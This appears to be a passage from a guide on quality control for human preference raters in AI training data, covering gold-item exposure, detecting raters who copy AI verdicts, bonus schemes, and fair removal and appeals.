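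Comparing new raters' scores on the two sets measures the difference in difficulty, because both sets are new to them. If they score 93% on the old items and 89% on the fresh ones, with 400 answers to each, the fresh set is about four points harder. That leaves ten points of the experienced rater's gap unexplained, with a standard error of about five, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to accuse the rater.

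The test works better if the project plans for it when writing the gold. The project can write 400 items together, release a random half and hold the rest back for two months. The two halves should then be about equally difficult and have about the same share of wrong keys, so a later gap in rater accuracy between them would point to exposure. If the project corrects or retires items in the released half, it should apply the same review to the held-back half before comparing them.

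The test can also help distinguish a rater's own memory from leaks. Some items will be new to a particular rater but have been in the queue for months. If the rater does better on these than on fresh items, memory can't be the reason. Other raters may have discussed the older items, or the older items may be easier. The newcomers' scores can help check whether they are easier.

Detecting smaller gaps requires pooling results from the whole team. For a single rater, a project would need about 380 answers each to old and fresh items to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 96% to 91%. If 50 raters each answer ten old and ten fresh items, a five-point gap in their pooled results will be about three standard errors. Pooling can hide a gap that is limited to a few raters, though. If only five of the 50 recognise old items and each has a 14-point gap, the team's gap will be 1.4 points.

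### Gold against live work

If raters recognise gold items by how they look or how easy they are, they may recognise fresh gold items too, and their scores on old and fresh items will be equally inflated. To check for this, a project can have trusted reviewers judge a random sample of a rater's live pairs without seeing the rater's choices, then compare the rater's accuracy on those pairs with their accuracy on gold.

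Comparing a rater's accuracy on gold items with their agreement with experts on live items is fair only when the live pairs have clear answers. On pairs where 90% of careful judges prefer the same response, a careful rater agrees with a single expert only 82% of the time. A rater with 96% accuracy on gold and 80% agreement on a random live sample may have done nothing wrong. If reviewers first narrow the sample to pairs on which nearly all of them agree, ambiguity is a much less plausible explanation for the same 16-point gap. Including some gold items in the audit also lets reviewers check that their own standard matches the answer key.

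Time is the easiest evidence to collect. Raters who recognise tests and take extra care may spend a median of 90 seconds on gold items but only 35 on live pairs of similar length. Raters who remember an answer show the opposite pattern, perhaps 12 seconds on a repeated item and 70 on a fresh one. Both behaviours inflate gold accuracy. But gold items with planted factual errors can take longer to check, and obvious ones can take less time, so the team should again compare the rater with newcomers. It should compare medians rather than means, because one long break can double a mean.

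Another warning sign is that the whole team's accuracy on gold items rises while its audited accuracy stays the same. If raters were improving with practice, both should rise.

### Renewing the gold

In principle, a project can fairly easily prevent raters from recognising gold items through reuse. It never shows a rater the same item twice, and it retires each item after a fixed number of answers from the whole team. The right limit depends on how fast the project can replace items. A team of 50 that gives 500 answers to gold items a day will need 20 new items a day if each is retired after 25 answers, or ten if each is retired after 50.

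Retiring items very early means writing more replacements. It can also leave bad keys undetected, because the rule for finding them needs about 20 answers from reliable raters, and an item retired after ten answers has too few. Retired items can still serve as training examples with visible answers, as long as they never return to the hidden set.

Programs can generate some of the replacements, as Oleson and colleagues proposed in 2011. For AI responses, a program could copy a verified answer and change a date, quantity or name in the copy. The question about the minutes in three and a half hours could become one about the seconds in four and a quarter minutes. People should check a sample of the results, because a change meant to make one answer wrong can occasionally make both wrong.

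A project that makes five variants of each of 40 originals has 200 items, but a rater who has seen one variant may recognise the other four. At ten items a day, that rater will have seen a variant of all 40 originals after four days. Variants are more useful against leaks, because different raters see different versions. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* avoided the problem with 11,290 unique checks, but verifying pictures takes much less work than writing convincing AI responses.

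Replacements for gold items that raters have come to recognise are hardest to spot when they are drawn from live items. *How Many Workers to Ask?* proposes starting with a small gold set and using the combined answers of several workers to make a much larger one. For comparison pairs, the project can send random live items to a panel and add to the gold set those on which at least nine of ten people agree.

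The original rater's answer can count as well. That rater judged the pair before anyone had decided to use it as a test, so they could not have recognised it as one. This makes later review the soundest way to measure a rater who seems to know the gold items. However, if 40% of live pairs have clear answers, getting 100 usable answers from one rater means reviewing 250 pairs. With ten votes per pair and two minutes per vote, that takes more than 80 hours. A project can save time by ending the review of a pair as soon as two reviewers disagree with the majority, and can then plant the 100 clear pairs in other raters' queues.

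### How common AI-assisted rating is

Raters can also pass gold items without recognising them by asking an AI system which response is better. If they submit its answer without reading the responses themselves, the project pays for an AI preference recorded as a human one.

The best recent evidence comes from writing tasks. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had used crowdsourcing to collect written answers, 44 said they had seen answers produced with a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% said so, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting such answers. Researchers worried about the problem may also have been more likely to respond.

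The 44% is the share of researchers who had seen this at least once, so it doesn't measure how many workers do it. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. Nine respondents to Velutharambath and colleagues' own survey admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of it, which the instructions hadn't forbidden.

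It's unclear how these figures apply to preference work. Clicking a button takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters save less time by using an AI system. But a rater who would otherwise have to read two long responses could still save several minutes, and a click contains no prose that might look machine-written.

Some AI use is legitimate. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI let annotators consult AI tools and compared several ways of labelling pairs. People working with a language model reached agreement rates of 87% and 77% on the paper's two measures, compared with 81% and 76% for people without one and 75% and 63% for the model alone. Combining the two helped most on objective tasks, where a model with tools can check facts or code. These results suggest that, with 2025 models, a rater who used AI to check a claim would improve the labels, while one who copied its verdict would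 make them worse.

A ban on all AI use would therefore lose some good work and be hard to enforce. Guidelines could instead allow raters to use AI systems for checking facts, running code and translating unfamiliar words, but not for deciding which of two birthday messages is better. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend giving workers concrete examples of permitted and forbidden uses and asking them to disclose what they did. In a preference queue, raters could disclose AI use by ticking a box on each pair, and the project could then compare labels made with and without help.

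### Why known-answer checks miss it

Attention checks didn't keep AI-written answers out of the surveyed researchers' data. Of the 44 researchers who had seen such answers, 31 had taken precautions, including 19 who had used attention checks and ten who had disabled copying and pasting. The checks may still have reduced AI use, since the survey has no comparable figures for researchers who saw none. But Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that AI-generated responses can pass standard quality checks and autonomous agents can complete whole surveys.

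Checks with clear answers are especially weak, because people and AI systems tend to agree on clear cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three political science PhD students classify the same texts, using instructions based on 14 published studies. They called a text clear if two of the students agreed on it, and compared the models with the third student.

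| Studies | Models' agreement with the third student on clear texts | On texts that divided the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with more reliable human labels | 89% | 66% |
| Seven with less reliable human labels | 81% | 65% |

In the same study, recent models agreed with the students more than the 165 crowd workers did. The workers had no training beyond the written instructions, and half of the texts they saw were those on which the models disagreed most. Still, if the same pattern holds for preference pairs, some raters would raise their gold accuracy by handing the work to an AI system, so gold items would reward behaviour that the project wants to prevent.

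Choosing gold items by reward-model certainty is likely to make this worse, because it selects pairs on which one AI system is confident, and the system a rater consults may well have learned similar preferences from similar data. Expert screening removes pairs whose answer looks wrong or doubtful, but leaves those on which people and AI systems agree.

Gold drawn from the clearest pairs can greatly overstate the accuracy of a rater who copies an AI system's answers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the AI gives the answer most careful people would give on 97% of the clearest tenth of pairs, from which the gold comes, and on 65% of the rest. A rater who copies it will have a gold accuracy of about 97%, but only 68% of their labels across the queue will match what most careful people prefer. A careful rater might score 98% on the same gold. Telling the two raters apart by their gold accuracy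 takes about 2,600 gold items, if the chance of flagging the careful rater and the chance of missing the copier are each to be 5%.

A project can test in an afternoon whether its gold items would catch raters who copy answers from AI, by running several current AI systems through the gold set. If the systems score as well as good raters, the gold items can still catch random clicking but not copying.

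The same exercise can find better items. Some pairs will have an answer that careful people agree on and the AI systems get wrong, perhaps because one response is polished but ignores part of the request. If careful raters get 85% of these right and someone copying an AI system gets 20%, a pass mark of six out of ten would fail about 1% of the careful raters and pass fewer than 1% of the copiers. These items need particularly thorough fact-checking, because the AI systems' answer may be the correct one. They also go out of date as models improve, so the project has to keep retesting them. A rater working independently may also be misled by the polish, so a failure justifies further investigation but doesn't prove copying.

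### Comparing raters with an AI system's answers

Software that detects AI-written text can't detect AI-generated preference labels, since a choice between two responses contains no text to analyse. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether a rater's answers contain information that an AI system's answers don't. The method is to have an AI system judge the pairs, group them by its verdict, and measure how well raters agree with each other within each group.

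Suppose an AI system prefers the first response in every pair in a group. Careful raters all prefer the second response in the same 10% of these pairs and the first in the rest. Each rater's score is how often they match a colleague on the same pair, minus how often their answer to one pair matches the colleague's answer to a different pair in the group.

| Rater, compared with a careful colleague | Match on the same pair | Match on different pairs | Score |
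|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100% | 82% | 18 points |
| Copies the AI system | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The copier looks like a good rater by ordinary agreement. The score is zero because the copier's answers give no information about which pairs careful people judge differently from the AI system. Careful raters would also score zero if they agreed with the system on every pair in the group, so the method needs pairs on which they sometimes disagree with it, and gold items with near-certain answers leave those out. It also needs several raters to judge each pair, so it can't be used in projects that collect only one label per pair.

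Zhang and colleagues checked their assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels, using five language models. They then tested the method on simulated cheaters who followed simple strategies, such as copying the AI system or answering at random on some items. The method was more robust than the alternatives when the crowd mixed different kinds of cheating. People who read the pair first and then decide whether to follow the AI system are much harder to detect, and the researchers say that detecting them may require checking a substantial number of answers against the truth. The method also relies on the project's AI system giving answers similar to those of the system the raters use. If the two differ, raters who copy the same outside system may agree with each other in ways that look like human judgment.

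The other signs are weaker. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 28 mentioned unusually fast completion and 28 an AI-like writing style. Speed is useful in a preference queue too, although it can't distinguish copying from random clicking. Style helps only if raters have to explain their choices, and even then a polished explanation doesn't show who made the choice. A rater working in a second language may have compared the responses carefully and then asked an AI system to correct the grammar. A short conversation in which the rater explains what was wrong with the responses they rejected in a few recent pairs would be better evidence than the wording of a written explanation.

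## Acting on the scores: feedback, pay, retraining and removal

A project can respond to a low score by correcting the answer key, talking to the rater, retraining them, giving their labels less weight, relabelling their past work or removing them. It makes sense to start with whatever takes the least effort and is easiest to undo, such as a ten-minute conversation, because removing a good rater by mistake takes away their income and deprives the project of their work.

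### Matching the response to the pattern

The right response depends on gold accuracy and self-consistency together, and on whether either has changed recently.

| Pattern | What to do first | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| Low gold accuracy, high self-consistency | Check the failed items and ask the rater to explain a few choices | Retrain a rater who misread a guideline; correct the key if the rater was right |
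| Good gold accuracy, low self-consistency | Compare reversals on easy pairs with reversals on close ones | Warn the rater only if they reverse easy choices; otherwise clarify the guidelines or allow "no preference" |
| Both low from the start | Check the interface, the language and the instructions | Remove the rater and relabel their work |
| Both good until recently | Ask what changed and plant more gold | Relabel the work done since the drop |
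| Low on one kind of task only | Stop sending the rater that kind of task | Retrain them, or keep them on the tasks they do well |

Feedback has to tell raters what they got wrong. A rater can't act on a score of 82%, but they can act on being told that they preferred three summaries with a wrong date. Feedback on a honeypot reveals that the item was a check, as visible gold does, so the project should use retired items as examples. Feedback on duplicates needs more care, because a rater who is told only to be more consistent may start choosing the longer response every time.

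Retraining works best for misunderstandings, and it should end with fresh gold items on the same guideline. There is less reason to expect it to cure carelessness. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, workers who wrote questions and answers about images barely changed over months. Their accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points for guessing the group average. But the analysis covered only people who completed at least 200 tasks, and nobody had tried to retrain them.

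Lowering a rater's weight keeps some of the value of their labels. Under the coin-flip model, the information in a label on a close pair falls with the square of the rater's commitment level, so a label from someone who judges 60% of pairs with care carries about 36% as much information as one from a fully careful rater. That may help explain why OpenAI's reward model didn't improve in 2020 when the researchers left out raters with poorer agreement. Weighting does little to correct for a rater who follows a fixed rule, because their errors are all in the same direction.

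A project should relabel only the work from the period when a rater's accuracy dropped. Suppose a rater gets 57 of 60 gold items right over three weeks and 11 of 20 in the fourth. At a 2% seeding rate, the fourth week contains 980 live labels, which would take about 33 hours to redo at two minutes each. A second rater could start by relabelling a random 100. If the two raters agree about as often as other pairs do, the project can probably keep the rest. The project shouldn't choose which labels to redo by whether they differ from the reward model's predictions, since correcting only those that differ would push the data towards its predictions.

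### How Meta removed raters from Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues describe one of the more detailed removal schemes for preference data. A labelling vendor hired the raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. They worked in two waves, in April and May and in September and October 2025. Each rater held conversations of two to four turns with a model and chose their favourite of four responses at every turn.

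Raters were instructed to rely solely on their own opinions, so Meta couldn't fairly fail anyone for an unusual taste. Its attention tests avoided this problem because only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, the prompt might ask for an essay for a high-school science project, and the other three responses would be a recipe, a joke and a reply about booking a Mediterranean cruise.

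Every rater began with ten training conversations, and 9.4% of the tasks in this phase were attention tests. Meta removed anyone who failed two or more. How strict this was depends on whether a task was a whole conversation or a single turn. If it was a conversation, raters saw about one test each on average, and with random placement only about a quarter of them would have seen two or more. If it was a turn, they saw roughly two to four. Someone choosing at random fails each test three times in four, so the rule would catch 56% of random clickers with two tests and 95% with four. It would almost never remove a careful rater, since someone who slips on 2% of tests would fail two out of four about once in 430 times.

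Raters also had to justify every choice during training. Auditors from Meta and the vendor graded the explanations in more than 1,000 randomly chosen conversations as high, medium or low quality. A queue of 500 could start the main work only if at least 85% of its audited explanations were medium or high quality and it met the 85% pass rate on attention tests.

In the main phase, Meta removed people who wrote two or more low-quality explanations, pasted the same feedback repeatedly, or were suspected of using AI tools to write feedback. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 people who had failed multiple checks; 3,603 people contributed to the published dataset. Zhang and colleagues say they relied mainly on extra guidance, but they don't break down the removals by cause.

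The later removals therefore depended on how well raters explained their choices in writing. Raters had to write in English, even if they compared responses in Hindi or Portuguese, so that the vendor could audit every region. The vendor had screened for some proficiency, but a thoughtful rater with limited English could still write thin explanations. Removing such raters would work against the purpose of a dataset meant to capture how preferences vary between countries. An auditor who reads the rater's own language would reduce this risk.

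### Protecting raters from a single slip

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) describes an experiment that handled mistakes another way. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether short descriptions matched parts of images. Each task had 58 questions, three of them attention checks, and took about four minutes. The system rejected a task if it left the worker's score on their last 30 checks below a threshold of either 96% or 70%.

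The system made an exception for tasks in which the worker passed all three checks, accepting them even if the worker's overall score was below the 96% threshold. Someone with a true accuracy of 94%, the average in the preliminary test, would be below the threshold after about 54% of tasks, but with the exception would have only about 14% of their tasks rejected. A worker clicking at random would pass all three checks one time in eight, so the exception let little bad work through.

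The researchers divided 1,134 workers into four groups, varying the accuracy threshold (70% or 96%) and whether workers could see their scores. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, and neither factor had a significant effect on it. The 96% threshold mainly made people leave. Of the 267 workers who had to meet it and could see their scores, 200 stopped after falling below it. When the threshold was 70% and scores were visible, nearly everyone who fell below 96% carried on, and many later rose back above it.

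Many of those 200 were probably ordinary workers having an unlucky run. The checks were obvious mismatches, such as "a very tall sailboat" for a picture of a woman in a white dress, so the result may not apply to subtle gold items. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a tougher pass mark alone will make raters more careful. The exception also adapts easily to preference work, where a project could withhold any penalty while a rater's most recent gold answers are all correct.

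### Bonuses tied to planted items

Paying everyone more doesn't reliably improve their work. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment that offered people $2, $4, $6 or $8 for the same task and found no clear effect on performance. Most of the studies it cites agree, though one found that higher pay helped. By contrast, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* cites a 2011 study in which rewards based on their answers to gold questions made workers more accurate.

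The simplest way to link pay to gold-item scores is a bonus for reaching a pass mark, but it gives raters little reason to score above that mark. The table compares a £100 bonus for getting at least 80 of 100 gold items right with a payment of £2 for each right answer above 50, the score expected from guessing.

| Rater's true accuracy | Average pay from the pass-or-fail bonus | Average pay from the proportional bonus |
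|---|---|---|
| 95% | £100 | £90 |
| 90% | £99.90 | £80 |
| 85% | £93 | £70 |
| 80% | £56 | £60 |

Under the pass-or-fail bonus, a rater whose accuracy slips from 95% to 90% loses about 10p. Slipping from 90% to 85% costs another £7, and from 85% to 80% another £37. A rater who wants to save effort will therefore aim for a little above the cut-off. Under the proportional bonus, every five-point drop costs £10.

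Liu and colleagues analyse this choice with a principal-agent model, the economists' standard way of describing an employer who can't observe how hard someone works. The rater chooses a commitment level η. More care costs more effort, and the rater also dislikes unpredictable pay. The researchers compare what the company gains under each scheme with an ideal case in which it could observe η directly. With n planted items, each carrying information I about η, the shortfall from the ideal is proportional to:

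pass-or-fail bonus: 1/√(I × n × log n)

proportional pay: 1/(I × n)

Increasing the number of checks from 50 to 200 cuts the shortfall to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to about 43% under a pass-or-fail bonus. Cutting it to a tenth of its 50-check level takes 500 checks under proportional pay and about 2,500 under the bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no payment scheme can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than proportional pay.

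The difference comes from luck. People who dislike risk want to be paid more when their pay depends partly on chance, and the company bears that cost. Under proportional pay, extra checks average out the luck. Under the bonus, extra checks also make it safer to work closer to the cut-off, so raters ease off and still have a real chance of missing the bonus. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* finds the same slow rate for a wider class of scores, and describes raters as "shrinking" their effort towards the boundary.

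The result assumes that raters can vary their effort continuously and that they dislike risk. Frick, Iijima and Ishii earlier found that when people can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, a pass-or-fail bonus approaches the ideal exponentially fast as the number of checks grows. Liu and colleagues reasonably reply that care is a matter of degree. If raters cared only about their average pay, proportional pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks.

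More informative checks reduce the shortfall under either pay scheme. For example, replacing each expert check with a duplicate that carries nine times as much information would cut the shortfall to a ninth of its size under proportional pay and to a third under a pass-or-fail bonus.

These results come from theory and simulation, and neither paper tested the two schemes on working raters. The rates describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, so they can't show which scheme is better at 30 checks. The image experiment is also some evidence against the prediction that people ease off, since workers who knew that 70% was enough still averaged about 94%. The checks may have been so easy that slacking saved little effort, whereas a preference rater can save several minutes by skimming two long responses.

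Paying for self-consistency has a more serious problem, because it also rewards raters who always pick the longer response. A project that pays a consistency bonus should withhold it from anyone who fails gold items on which such shortcuts give the wrong answer.

Any such payment should come on top of a wage that covers the rater's time. Even proportional pay varies by chance. For a rater with 90% accuracy, the payment has a standard deviation of £6 with 100 gold items, but about £13 with 20 items and the same maximum payment. Monthly bonuses are therefore fairer than weekly ones, because they are based on more items. Proportional pay also limits the damage from a wrong key, which costs the rater £2 instead of possibly the whole £100.

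### When the decision is wrong

Removed raters may lose money they have already earned. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* opens with a Reddit post by someone who claimed to have made almost $2,000 on Outlier, a platform for AI training work. The poster wrote that people tried to cheat the system and then complained that they "got kicked off and didn't get paid". The poster had kept the job, so this account doesn't show how many of the others really cheated.

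On Mechanical Turk, a rejected task can also disqualify a worker from future jobs, because employers often admit only people with a high approval rate. The image experiment required 95%. Saravanos and colleagues required 98%, at least 1,000 approved tasks and Amazon's "Master" status. A worker at exactly 98% needs 49 approvals to make up for one rejection.

Even among these elite workers, the choice of check largely determined who failed. Saravanos and colleagues gave 564 of them a survey that paid more than $22 an hour and contained three kinds of check. At least one check was failed by 126 people (22%), but only six failed all three. Most of the failures came from the honesty check, which presented two statements about whether people had paid enough attention and failed anyone who didn't "strongly agree" with both, including people who chose "agree". A preference project that removed people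 for failing any one check could lose a fifth of its workforce to a badly designed question. It should look for at least two kinds of evidence that could be wrong for different reasons, such as missed gold items and implausibly short reading times.

Raters whose judgments differ for good reason are the hardest to protect. Removing them also changes the data. Filtering people by how consistently they rated harm, for instance, flipped the majority label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Before removing anyone, a project should compare failure rates by language, country and professional background. A large gap between groups on one item may be due to a problem with the translation or the answer key.

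An appeal gives the project a chance to find such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues don't mention one when they describe their quality checks. A workable process would show the rater the guideline behind each failure, with retired items as examples, and let them respond in their own language. Someone who didn't write the key or make the original decision would then review the case. The project should pay for completed work in the meantime, unless it has strong evidence of fraud.

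If the scores are in dispute, the project can collect more. Suppose a one-week cut-off would remove 22 good raters and 38 weak ones, as in the earlier example of a pass mark of 16 out of 20. If all 60 were given another 100 gold items, with a pass mark of 80, almost all the good raters would pass and only about one of the weak ones would. The project should hide the new items in ordinary paid work.

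### A worked decision

Suppose a rater judges 200 pairs a day for five days. They get 41 of 50 gold items right (82%) and give consistent answers on 33 of 40 order-swapped duplicates (82.5%). Good raters on the project average 90% on gold, and the pass mark is 80%.

These scores don't justify a penalty. The rater's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 90%, and their true self-consistency from 68% to 91%. About 6% of raters with a true accuracy of 90% would score 41 or lower, or about three in a team of 50. A score of exactly 41 is about 1.5 times as likely from a rater with 90% accuracy as from one with 70%.

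Together, the two scores suggest that the rater isn't guessing. If coin flips caused the gold errors, the rater's commitment level would be about 65%. On ordinary pairs with some close calls (a δ of 0.3), such a rater would be consistent on about 29 of 40 duplicates and would reach 33 about one time in nine. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason to check first for a wrong key or a misunderstood guideline.

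The project manager therefore checks each of the 50 gold items and finds five that more than a quarter of the reliable raters failed. This rater failed three of those five and passed two. The manager sets aside all five, since dropping only the three failures would inflate the score. The rater now has 39 right out of 45, or 87%, with an interval of 74% to 94%.

Next, the manager sorts the six remaining failures by task. Four are among the nine safety items, where the accepted answer follows a guideline that changed the week before. The rater got 34 of the other 36 items right. If the six failures had fallen at random, four or more would be safety items only about 1% of the time. The recent guideline change makes this cluster believable, though a manager who sorts failures in enough ways will eventually find a cluster by chance.

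The seven inconsistent duplicates should also be checked. Because the responses swapped sides, a rater who reversed their preference clicked the same side both times. Seven reversals all on the left would suggest a habit of clicking left. Here, the rater changed to "no preference" on two of the seven, and the five reversals split three to two between left and right. Most are on pairs where the rater had first called one response "slightly better". The rater's reading times are similar on gold and live pairs, and normal for the team.

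The manager then talks to the rater and learns that they were using the old version of the safety guideline. The manager sends them the new one with a few retired examples, and has someone else relabel the rater's safety pairs from that week. If safety makes up a fifth of the queue, that is about 180 pairs, or six hours' work. The rater's other labels stay in the dataset at full weight, and their pay doesn't change.

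For the next two and a half days, the project raises the rater's gold rate to 20%, with extra safety items, and decides in advance how it will act on the score from the 100 new answers. A score of 80 or more returns the rater to normal checks. A score of 72 or less puts the whole confidence interval below 80% and leads to a pause and a review, and the rater may be removed if they can't explain the errors. A score from 73 to 79 leads to more gold items and another conversation.

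The decision would have been different if the rater had failed a range of easy items, chosen the left-hand response in every reversal, and spent only a few seconds reading each item. The project could then have paused the rater's work that day, while still paying for the hours already worked and hearing the rater's explanation before making the removal final.
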